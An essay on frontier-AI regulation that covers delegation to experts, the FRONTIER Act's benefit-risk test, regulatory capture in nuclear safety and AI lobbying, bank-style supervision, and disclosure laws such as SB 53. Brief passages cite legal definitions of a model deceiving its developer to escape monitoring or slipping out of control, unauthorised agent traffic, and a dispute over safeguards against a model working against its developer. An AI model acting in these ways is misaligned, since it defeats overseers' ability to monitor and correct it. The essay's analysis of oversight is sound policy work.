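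Breyer blamed a circle in which public alarm led Congress to write rigid laws, agencies filled gaps in the science with cautious assumptions, and the results caused more alarm. His remedy was a small, central group of civil servants with experience in the regulatory agencies, Congress and the White House budget office. It would compare risks across government and move effort to where it would save the most lives. Breyer thought the group would need prestige, authority and some protection from politics, and he hoped its results would gradually win the public's trust.

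A similar group for frontier AI might decide how to divide a limited number of specialists among work on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over models. If each department chose for itself, they might all focus on whichever danger had been in the news.

Critics object that the group would be deciding matters of value under the name of science. Sheila Jasanoff had already shown in *The Fifth Branch* (1990) that scientific advisers to American regulators could not neatly separate the science from the policy, because they had to decide which harms to study and how cautious to be where evidence was lacking. The psychologist Paul Slovic found that ordinary people judge a danger by more than the expected number of deaths, including whether it is familiar, whether the people exposed to it chose it and whether it could kill many people at once. Someone who thinks a thousand deaths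 in one afternoon are worse than a thousand scattered deaths is making a value judgement.

Defenders of expert control reply that the public makes mistakes, and that people die when governments ignore those mistakes. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people often react to how terrible an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is. He thought governments should respect the public's values but not act on its factual errors. Breyer's defenders can add that a system driven by headlines and lawsuits was never especially democratic, and that Congress could overrule the central group if it disagreed.

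I think the reply works better for toxic waste than for AI. Toxicologists can compare a chemical with others they have studied for decades, but no comparable record exists for catastrophes caused by frontier models. A panel's estimate would therefore rely more on personal judgement, and the public would have less reason to accept that its own fears were errors. A central group could still coordinate testing sensibly, but its ranking of the dangers would need much more public explanation than Breyer's version did.

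### Tucker's tests

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, turned many of these ideas into conditions for delegation in *Unelected Power* (2018). He argues that legislators should give a task to an independent agency only if they can set it a clear goal and check whether it is succeeding, society has broadly settled what it wants, and politicians would otherwise struggle to keep their commitment. In his view, the agency should not make large choices about values or about who wins and loses. British monetary policy fits these conditions quite well. The government sets an inflation target, the Bank chooses interest rates to meet it, and anyone can compare the published inflation rate with the target.

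**Is the aim clear?** A regulator told to prevent AI catastrophes would have a reasonably clear aim, because "catastrophe" can be defined fairly precisely, whereas "make AI safe" would be too vague. The bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The bill excludes dangers from information that people can easily find elsewhere and from lawful activity by the federal government. The aim would be less clear if the regulator also had to promote American AI companies, as the rest of the Commerce Department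 does.

**Can anybody tell whether the regulator is succeeding?** Frontier AI passes this test only partly. Legislators can judge a central bank by monthly inflation figures, but a catastrophe might never happen even under a careless AI regulator. They could instead watch for warning signs, such as the critical safety incidents defined in the bill. These include the theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that greatly increases the danger. All of these can happen without anyone being injured. But a rise in reported incidents would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that models had become more dangerous or that developers had become more honest.

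Legislators have not settled the value choices about frontier AI. Some members of Congress want to pause advanced development, while others worry mainly about rules that slow it down. They disagree about more than the chance of a disaster, since people who agreed on that chance could still disagree about whether the benefits justified the risk. Under Tucker's approach, legislators would make that value choice before delegating the technical work that follows from it.

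### Do the benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk?

The FRONTIER Act has a rule for making this choice but leaves most of the difficult parts open. A very large developer's safety measures must achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Measures meet this standard if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Licensed private assessors would apply the standard using methods that they proposed and the Under Secretary approved.

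The most obvious way to apply it is to compare expected values. Imagine a model that will bring $20 billion of benefits in a year. An assessor thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will cause an incident that year in which 10,000 people die, and values each life at $10 million, a round figure a little below those that US agencies tend to use. The expected loss is:

1/1,000 × 10,000 deaths × $10 million = $100 million

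The benefits are 200 times the expected loss, so the model passes easily. It would still pass if the chance of disaster were 1 in 10, because the expected loss would be $10 billion. It would fail only once the chance reached 1 in 5.

Most people would probably be horrified by a product with a 1 in 10 chance of killing 10,000 people within a year. British safety regulators have used a very different rule for industrial sites. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Under that rule the model would fail even if its chance of causing those 10,000 deaths were 1 in 1,000, however large its benefits. The bill doesn't require assessors to use simple expected values, so a cautious assessor could give extra weight to large disasters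 while another might not, and both could claim to be following the law.

The calculation mixes evidence and choice at every step:

| Step | What tests and data can help to estimate | What somebody has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Sales, working time saved, scientific results | Whether to count company profits or military advantage, and over how many years |
| Chance of a catastrophe | How much the model helps an attacker, and how often testers defeat its safeguards | Which figure to use when the evidence supports a wide range |
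| Size of a catastrophe | Likely deaths and damage in a particular attack | The money value of a life, and whether deaths abroad count equally |
| Comparison | The arithmetic | How much extra weight to give very large disasters, and whether gains for some can justify danger to others |

Congress would make some of these choices in the bill, such as setting the threshold at more than 50 casualties and excluding falls in a company's share price from property damage. But the bill defines catastrophic risk in detail and never defines a benefit, which biases the comparison towards release. An assessor could count every small convenience as a benefit, while an accident that killed 40 people and did little damage to property would not count as a catastrophe.

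The benchmark also tests only whether total benefits exceed the risk. In the example, a $1 million safeguard might halve the danger, reducing the expected loss by $50 million. The benchmark would not require it, because the model has already passed without it, though another rule might. A more useful model could also be more dangerous and still pass, even if its benefits went mainly to paying customers while everybody shared the danger, which Majone would have recognised as redistribution.

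Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends the bill for leaving technical decisions to outside experts, arguing that detailed standards written into a statute would soon be out of date. This is a good reason to keep particular tests out of the law, but a weaker reason to leave out a limit on risk, because a new kind of model may need a new test without changing how many deaths the public is willing to risk.

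Nobody can yet measure the chance of an AI catastrophe with much confidence, so a developer facing a numerical limit might produce whatever number the law required. Congress might also fail to agree on a limit. It could instead tell the Under Secretary to propose the weights for lives, benefits and very large disasters in a public rule, and then vote on them. Assessors would then have to use those weights rather than choose their own, though they could still disagree about the evidence.

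The courts probably wouldn't force Congress to go this far. Caputo explains that American law requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and to be extremely explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Courts have accepted principles as loose as "the public interest", so the benchmark could well be lawful and still fail Tucker's test. Caputo divides the work in a similar way in discussing when people should let AI systems make governance decisions. An AI system might research a risk threshold, but an accountable human might still need to accept or reject it.

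### Power that somebody can use

Tucker's tests help legislators decide what to delegate. They are less useful for judging whether the official given that power could stop a powerful company in practice, which is the main concern of Rosenbacke and colleagues. In *Who Can Say No?*, they argue that control requires authority, information, independence and accountability together, all in time to change the outcome. An official with complete information about a dangerous model has no control without the authority to stop it. Even an official with both information and authority may do nothing if the company decides whether they keep their job.

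The existing and proposed bodies each lack something on this list. The UK's AI Security Institute lacks authority, and the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would lack independence from the Commerce Secretary.

A regulator can have all the necessary powers and still not use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, which had broad powers and worried about Credit Suisse for years but didn't use the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. They therefore want evidence that somebody has used or tested a power to stop a model, and want supervisors to record their decisions not to act. They admit their proposals are untested for AI, and three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of review.

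Their plan also leaves Tucker's question about values unanswered. Each company would first publish its own rule for which checks it must finish before it trains or releases the next model. Later, an independent body would define a complete review, and an outside supervisor could stop work that crossed an agreed line. This might make it possible in practice to refuse a company permission to proceed. But the company would choose the first line, and the plan never requires elected politicians to decide how much risk the line should allow.

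## How do regulators come to depend on the industries they oversee?

Other regulators besides FINMA have left strong powers unused while a company got into trouble. Officials may hold back out of caution or because they believe the company will fix the problem, but critics usually suspect regulatory capture. Scholars have argued for more than fifty years about how capture happens and how to prove it.

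### How an industry gains influence

The economist George Stigler started the modern debate with *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them and that it works mainly for their benefit. Part of the explanation is that each company has far more at stake than each member of the public. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $200 million each and benefit 100 million people by $10 each. Each side has $1 billion at stake, but each company can afford a team of lawyers to fight the rule, while hardly anybody will give up an afternoon to defend $10. Because the gains from blocking the rule go to a few companies and the losses are spread across millions of people, the companies may well win even when the rule is worth having.

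Stigler was thinking mostly of companies that use regulation to keep competitors out. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let in a new major airline since 1938. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 over the objections of most large carriers, so an industry can lose this kind of protection.

Companies can also gain influence through jobs. An official who hopes to work for a company has a reason not to annoy it. In 2018 the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But an official may also impress future employers by enforcing the rules strictly. A 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers who left the Securities and Exchange Commission for firms that defend companies had, on the whole, been tougher enforcers.

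Regulators' dependence on companies for information is harder to avoid, because a company knows its own product best. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for expertise to the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests at stake. The FAA even let Boeing employees do some of its certification work. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) lists this dependence alongside lobbying and the overlap between officials' and companies' professional networks.

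Those networks can produce a shared outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak called cultural capture. Regulators may adopt an industry's assumptions without exchanging favours, because they admire its experts or move in the same social circles. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also stresses that capture need not be corrupt, and warns that a central AI regulator would attract pressure from many groups besides AI companies, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers who might want it to protect their jobs.

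### What counts as proof

A company's opponents can describe almost any decision in its favour as regulatory capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss therefore set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone who alleges capture should explain what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Under this standard, a regulator isn't captured just because it makes an honest mistake or agrees with a company for good reasons.

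Carpenter and Moss also distinguished strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be without the regulation, from weak capture, in which the regulation still does some good but less than it should. When capture is weak, repairing the regulator makes more sense than abolishing it, although people often cite capture as a reason to have no regulator at all.

Requiring proof of intent makes accusations of capture more careful, but it could also leave out cases of real harm. Companies rarely write down that they mean to weaken a safety rule, and cultural capture may not involve any plan. Serious failures can happen even where intent is hard to establish, as the cases of two nuclear regulators show.

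### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress told the US Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and to make sure the stations were safe. The commission had plenty of expertise, since its national laboratories employed some of the world's best reactor scientists.

A 1957 study for the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated that a severe reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. When an update in the mid-1960s produced worse figures, partly because the planned reactors were larger, the commission withheld the results until 1973.

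In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho ran small-scale tests of the emergency systems meant to cool a reactor's core if it lost its water. Much of the emergency water never reached the core. The Atomic Energy Commission issued interim rules and began public hearings in 1972. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, obtained internal documents and questioned witnesses at length. They found that some of the commission's own scientists seriously doubted the rules.

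A memo from the same year shows how the two jobs could be confused. Stephen Hanauer, a senior safety adviser, had suggested that the commission stop accepting a compact type of containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. Joseph Hendrie, a licensing official, found the idea attractive but warned that reversing the policy "could well be the end of nuclear power". An official with no duty to promote nuclear power might still have worried about this, but would have had less reason to treat it as a safety argument.

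The commission's conflicting mandate probably did the most damage. Weak expertise was not the problem, and secrecy mattered mainly because it kept outsiders from learning what the experts already knew. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this case is harder to call capture because, although the industry lobbied, Congress had given the commission its promotional role.

Congress voted to abolish the commission in 1974, giving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and development to another agency. Many of the NRC's staff came from the old commission, so some kept its outlook at first. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC.

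### Japan before Fukushima

Japan made a similar mistake with a weaker regulator. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. All three had the type of containment that Hanauer had questioned in 1972.

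A commission appointed by Japan's parliament interviewed more than 1,100 people about the Fukushima nuclear disaster and reported in July 2012. It blamed long-standing collusion between regulators and the industry and found that the disaster could have been avoided, according to Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators*. The safety agency and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. In the 1990s, another official nuclear safety body had asked power companies to write the justification for not preparing for a long blackout.

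The commission said that the regulators' lack of expertise had led to capture. Japanese civil servants often change posts every two or three years, so an official might leave nuclear safety soon after learning the subject. The agency's staff also had careers in the ministry to think about, so an ambitious official had little reason to challenge an industry that the ministry supported.

Secrecy contributed to the regulator's failure but doesn't fully explain it. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the company did not give the regulator that figure until four days before the disaster. But in 2009 the geologist Yukinobu Okamura warned an official panel about an enormous tsunami that struck the same region in 869, and the regulator still let TEPCO postpone a decision. The regulator knew enough to ask much harder questions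 than it did, so its conflicting mandate and weak expertise probably mattered more than secrecy.

A ten-year review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) describes the older Japanese approach as "homework style" regulation. The regulator set tasks, and everybody treated the plant as safe once the operator had completed them. The review contrasts this with setting an objective, such as preventing harm to residents in an accident, and letting the operator choose how to meet it. The second approach needs better regulators, because they have to judge whether the operator's plan would work. An AI regulator could easily fall into the homework style by checking that a safety framework covers all the required topics without being able to tell whether its safeguards would work.

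Japan replaced the agency in September 2012 with a regulator outside the economy ministry, and restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. American AI policy has moved in the other direction. When the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, it asked the new centre both to test models and to protect American companies from "burdensome" foreign regulation. This conflict is milder than the Atomic Energy Commission's because CAISI is not a regulator. The conflict would become more serious if Congress gave CAISI the power to license assessors, as the June 2026 draft proposed, without removing the promotional work.

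### Influence on AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked experts how companies were influencing American policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, when the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were not yet enforcing any rules for general-purpose models. The experts were mostly academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, but they included a current and a former congressional staffer. The researchers invited nobody who then worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

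| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby through private meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers or supply the computing power they need | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts or publicise favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from deference to technical skill and prestige | 7 |
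| Media capture | Sponsor content and build ties with journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Support politicians or offer them opportunities | 4 |
| Information overload | Submit more material than officials can assess | 1 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none, a danger closer to the Japanese case than to Stigler's example of the airlines. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought new barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars.

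These counts deserve only limited weight because Wei and colleagues did not choose a random sample, and the table may have prompted some answers. The counts also record which channels experts considered important, not how often companies used them or whether they worked. Each expert who mentioned a channel added one to its total, whether they had seen it used many times or only heard about it.

The experts disagreed about staff moving between government and industry. Some saw no major problem yet, while others expected the problem to grow once there were rules to interpret. One expert compared AI with the young nuclear industry of the 1950s and thought such moves especially likely, because few credible leaders on AI policy were independent of the industry and would turn down a job in it after leaving government. Since then, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute,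 has joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. Officials still in government can see that a good relationship with a developer might lead to a job, though neither move shows that anybody did a company a favour in office.

Higher pay also gives regulators' staff a reason to notice jobs in industry. The ordinary US federal pay scale was capped at about $195,000 a year in 2025, while leading AI developers advertised research jobs with salaries above $300,000, excluding shares. Some public bodies can pay more than the scale allows, but they would struggle to match the value of a successful company's shares.

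The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington also rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them, according to figures cited by Wei and colleagues. In August 2025, a political group called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. This is fairly clear evidence of intent to influence policy, but it does not show that policy changed or that the public was harmed, so it meets only part of Carpenter and Moss's standard.

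Recent research gives a mixed picture of how much of this amounts to capture. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), treats the problem as an emergency. The researchers examined 100 news stories published around the EU AI Act negotiations and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. They identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms, and attempts to shape the public story were among the most common. According to a summary from the Social Science Research Council, they also counted violations and disputed interpretations of copyright, privacy and other laws. A company that breaks a copyright law may do harm without influencing any regulator, so the total includes conduct that Carpenter and Moss would not call capture. News stories also tend to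 describe the conflicts that reporters find interesting, so the sample may be skewed towards those.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used software to extract the evidence cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Companies' comments contained fewer citations for their length than other people's, the opposite of what would be expected if companies were overwhelming officials with technical studies. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to capture.

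This is useful evidence against one theory, but it is less relevant to frontier developers' greatest advantage, which is their private knowledge of their own models. A developer that cites no studies can still be the only party that knows how its unreleased model behaved in testing. Tran and colleagues measured the evidence that commenters supplied but not how far officials followed it, and their data did not cover private meetings.

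Officials still depend on developers' discretion for much of their non-public information. Wallsten (2026) notes in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* that the International AI Safety Report, the work of more than 100 experts, found that policymakers could see little of how companies manage risks in practice. He also describes a model by the economist Steven Callander in which governments race to understand a new industry before it becomes powerful enough to shape its own rules. Officials can learn more by waiting, but companies can gain influence in the meantime.

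### Supervising developers like banks

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues that governments should supervise frontier AI companies as they already supervise banks, with access to internal information and discretion over how to respond. Under his proposal, a law would forbid companies from training models with more than a certain amount of computing power unless they accepted supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings.

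American bank supervisors keep permanent teams assigned to the largest banks, often with desks in the banks' offices. An AI supervisor could do the same at the few companies that build frontier models. Its staff might learn about a worrying test result on the same day as the company's managers, and could watch models that the company uses only internally. They might give informal advice first, then delay a release or revoke a licence if the danger was serious.

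The main attraction of supervision is that officials could learn before writing detailed rules. Wills admits that many of the worst risks from AI are still speculative, so a government that fixed its requirements today could easily choose the wrong ones. Supervisors could ask for changes at one company, see whether they helped, and recommend them to others.

But the same closeness can make supervisors dependent on the banks they oversee. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. He found too much deference to banks and a culture in which staff were reluctant to speak up. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors identified many of its weaknesses but were slow to make it fix them.

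An official who spends every day at a developer's office will probably come to like some of the people there, and will need them to explain things. Such an official might have asked about the unauthorised agent traffic that OpenAI's engineers noticed in May 2026, but might also have accepted the engineers' first view of it, particularly if nobody else in government understood the system well enough to disagree.

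Wills accepts that supervisors may become too deferential, especially where companies pay much more than the regulator, and that their access would make them a target for hackers. He thinks good design and hiring can keep these risks tolerable. The bank cases suggest that the design must include someone outside the embedded team who can challenge the team's judgement.

### Staying close without becoming dependent

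Guaranteed access is probably the most valuable protection, because officials with a legal right to test results can disagree with a company without needing its goodwill to do their work. The EU's AI Office can require access to a model, while the British institute and CAISI have to ask for it. A regulator with guaranteed access still needs people who know which results to request. Japan's regulator did too little with its legal authority over TEPCO, which was far greater than CAISI's authority over Anthropic.

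Higher pay would help with that. Paying 100 specialists an extra $300,000 each would cost $30 million a year, less than a third of the $100 million that the June 2026 draft offered CAISI. It wouldn't match the best private offers, but Wills expects some people to accept less for the chance to serve the public and make important decisions. Better pay also makes it easier to stay in government, which reduces the temptation to use the job to impress future employers in industry. Higher pay can't do much about shared assumptions, and many of Wei and colleagues' experts doubted that any targeted measure could.

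Rotating inspectors can reduce their personal ties to the companies they oversee. The NRC stations inspectors at every American nuclear power plant and has long limited how many years each can spend at one site. An AI regulator could similarly move its staff between developers, although there are only a few developers and staff would carry one company's secrets into another's offices. It should not move them out of the subject altogether, as Japan did with its officials. An inspector who moved from OpenAI to Google DeepMind would still be able to use most of their relevant knowledge after losing some friendships.

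The case is less clear for cooling-off periods, which stop officials from joining a company for some time after they leave government. Senior US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they recently examined. A year is a long time in AI, so a similar rule would remove much of the value of inside knowledge. It would also make government jobs less attractive to young engineers. The studies of patent examiners and securities lawyers have produced conflicting evidence on whether the prospect of industry jobs makes officials more lenient. A paid waiting period that covered only companies the official had personally supervised would deter fewer recruits than an industry-wide ban.

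Wallsten would also build expertise outside government, in a research institute with about fourteen scholars and $12 million a year. Donors could not take back their money, even if they disliked the results. The institute would study incentives and institutions rather than test models. It could tell a regulator whether safety frameworks were changing companies' behaviour, but not whether a particular model was safe to release.

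A public-interest advocate could argue about particular models. Many American states pay an official to represent consumers when power companies ask to raise their prices. The critics at the 1972 nuclear hearings did similar work without an official post and succeeded partly because they could obtain documents and question witnesses. If Congress added an advocate to the FRONTIER Act, the advocate could argue for an emergency order that the Commerce Secretary was reluctant to issue. The advocate would need a technical staff, security clearances and the right to see what the developer had shown the government.

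## What does publishing information achieve, and where does it fall short?

A law that makes companies publish information works only if somebody notices the information and acts on it. Most people would never read a frontier model's test results, but a public-interest advocate would know what to do with them. Researchers at Harvard have compared American disclosure laws covering food labels, toxic pollution, hospital errors and other subjects to find out when people notice and act on what is published.

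### From information to changed behaviour

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes six steps. A government requires disclosure, and companies release new information. Customers or other users take the information into account and change what they do. The companies then notice the change and respond. If any step fails, the law may achieve very little.

Published information can change people's behaviour without achieving its purpose. Congress required nutrition labels in 1990 to reduce heart disease and other chronic illnesses. A shopper who reads the label and picks biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat has changed behaviour without reducing the risk of heart disease. Fung and colleagues would not call the label effective in this case, even though it had an effect.

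People tend to use information when it helps them get something they want, reaches them while they are choosing and is easy to understand. Information about hospital errors meets almost none of these conditions. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that such errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and some states made hospitals disclose them. But most patients kept trusting their doctors and families, and many had little choice of hospital. Disclosure was also hard to enforce, because few people are present when an error happens and it takes an expert to tell an error from bad luck.

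Companies sometimes change their behaviour before the information about them is published. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first official figures came out, presumably because they could guess how the figures would look. Some may have cheated a little by switching to chemicals that did not have to be reported or by changing how they estimated their releases. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, examined eighteen disclosure policies and concluded that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for.

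Publishing information about frontier AI is probably least effective at changing what customers do. Somebody who avoids a dirty restaurant protects their own health, but somebody who gives up a dangerous model for a safer, less useful one accepts all the drawbacks of switching and gets hardly any of the benefit, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt other people. The readers who matter are therefore likely to be journalists, rival companies, legislators, prosecutors and large customers worried about their own security.

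### The Los Angeles restaurant grades

The best-known success of public disclosure comes from Los Angeles. In November 1997 a local television station showed hidden-camera film of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their inspection grade, A, B or C, in the window. The rule took effect in January 1998, but restaurants in individual cities could choose whether to display their grade until their city adopted the rule.

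*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) combined inspection results with hospital records and the tax records of 13,544 restaurants. Before grades were introduced, a restaurant's hygiene score had made no difference to its revenue. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than they would have with a B. Hygiene scores also rose by about 5%, but this could have been because kitchens were cleaner or because inspectors were more lenient. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003, which makes some grade inflation quite likely.

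Hospital admissions were a better test, since lenient grading by inspectors could not lower them. In 1998 admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Admissions for other digestive illnesses rose slightly in Los Angeles, so a general improvement in digestive health did not explain the fall. Using both comparisons, Jin and Leslie estimated that the grades cut food-related admissions by 20% where display was compulsory and by 13% where it was voluntary. They thought restaurants must have become cleaner, because customers moving to better restaurants could not explain the whole fall.

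Nearly 30 places around the world have adopted restaurant grades since then. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the debates they identified. But the illness finding did not hold up when they re-analysed it. The original study used hospital data from 1995 to 1999. They extended the records to cover 1983 to 2009 and added decades of reported illnesses, which revealed a huge salmonella outbreak in Southern California that peaked around 1994. Contaminated eggs from a single large ranch appear to have been the main cause.

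Illness was therefore already falling across Southern California when restaurant grading began. Northern California had no such fall because it had largely escaped the outbreak, so including it in the comparison made Los Angeles look unusually successful. Neighbouring Orange County had no restaurant grades, yet its reported salmonella cases fell from 20.3 to 12.0 per 100,000 people in 1998, while those in Los Angeles fell only from 20.0 to 16.1.

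Ho and colleagues also ran the original calculation on the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had changed its policy, yet the calculation showed about the same reduction in illness there as in Los Angeles. Another weakness of the original model was its assumption that food-related and other digestive illnesses would follow the same trend outside Los Angeles. When the researchers dropped that assumption and used a better comparison group, the effect disappeared.

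Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in an article with the same title. They maintained that foodborne illness had fallen relative to central and northern California, but agreed that the fall was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this hard to believe. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and the apparent benefit appeared throughout it in the first three months of 1998, when most Los Angeles restaurants had no grade to display yet.

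The critics have a much stronger case, but they haven't shown that grades do nothing for health. In a working-paper version, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader warned that their improved methods could miss even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions. They also did not challenge the findings about revenue and inspection scores. A later study, reported in Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018), found that salmonella infections in the city fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state after it introduced grades. But this is another before-and-after comparison, and it would mislead in the same way if something else had changed in the city.

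Restaurant grades probably change what customers and restaurants do, but nobody is sure how much illness they prevent. It will be even harder to show that publishing safety frameworks prevents AI catastrophes, because these are much rarer than food poisoning.

### SB 53 in practice

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A large developer that makes an important change to its safety framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and of outsiders' role in them. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

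The act had its first public test within weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that the company was treating as a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune, the group argued that the framework required safeguards to keep the model from deceiving or working against its developer, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act on its own over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

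This is more or less how disclosure is supposed to work. An outside group could compare a promise with a description of the model because both were published, and it thought it had found a mismatch. But only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so the group had to hope that officials would take up its complaint. The dispute was also over a sentence that OpenAI had written itself, so developers now have a reason to write vaguer ones.

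Readers can use published information to check whether a developer kept its promises, but they may struggle to tell whether a rival promised more. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own tests and danger thresholds, whereas Los Angeles inspectors marked every restaurant against the same 100-point checklist.

Because incident reports are confidential, outsiders also cannot tell how many incidents companies have reported so far, or whether they left any out.

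### The FRONTIER Act's reports and redactions

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would take over much of this system, and its sponsors name SB 53 among the state laws they want to displace (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan). The details of the federal version therefore matter even to Californians who are happy with SB 53.

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially changed model. The report would cover the model's intended uses, any restrictions on them, the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk with their results, and how far outsiders took part. Developers would have to provide the information in a machine-readable format, which would help researchers collect it. The Under Secretary could also prescribe a common layout, but developers could still run different tests.

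Developers could redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, their methods of preventing risks, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They would have to describe and justify each redaction and keep the redacted text for at least five years. The biggest improvement on SB 53 is that the Under Secretary would receive the unredacted version.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
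|---|---|---|
| Who holds the unredacted text | The developer | The developer and the Under Secretary |
| False statements it bans | Those about catastrophic risk, or about a large developer's compliance with its framework | Those made knowingly in a model report |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whether loss of control of a model counts as an incident | Only if it causes death or injury | Yes |

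Even so, "risk-prevention mechanisms" is a broad category. A developer could argue that almost any account of its safeguards would help an attacker, leaving the public with a heavily redacted report and an explanation for each redaction. The Under Secretary could set standards for these explanations. But the bill's section on redactions gives outsiders no way to challenge one, and it doesn't say what the Under Secretary should do if a redaction hides only embarrassing information.

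The bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives is also inconsistent about whether the Under Secretary receives the full yearly audits of large developers. The redaction rules entitle the Under Secretary to an unredacted copy of anything a developer publishes with redactions. The audit rules require the developer to send the Under Secretary only the redacted report, and provide access on request only to a redacted version. A developer with a bad audit would prefer to follow the audit rules, but Congress could remove the conflict by adding one sentence.

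Another exception would let a developer delay publishing its report if it supplies a model to customers under confidentiality rules for security reasons. The developer could send the report to the Under Secretary and wait to publish it until it releases the model more freely. This makes sense for a tool that helps a few companies find security flaws in their own networks. However, the bill sets no time limit, so a developer could supply a very capable model to selected customers for years without publishing a report.

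### Two incidents in 2026

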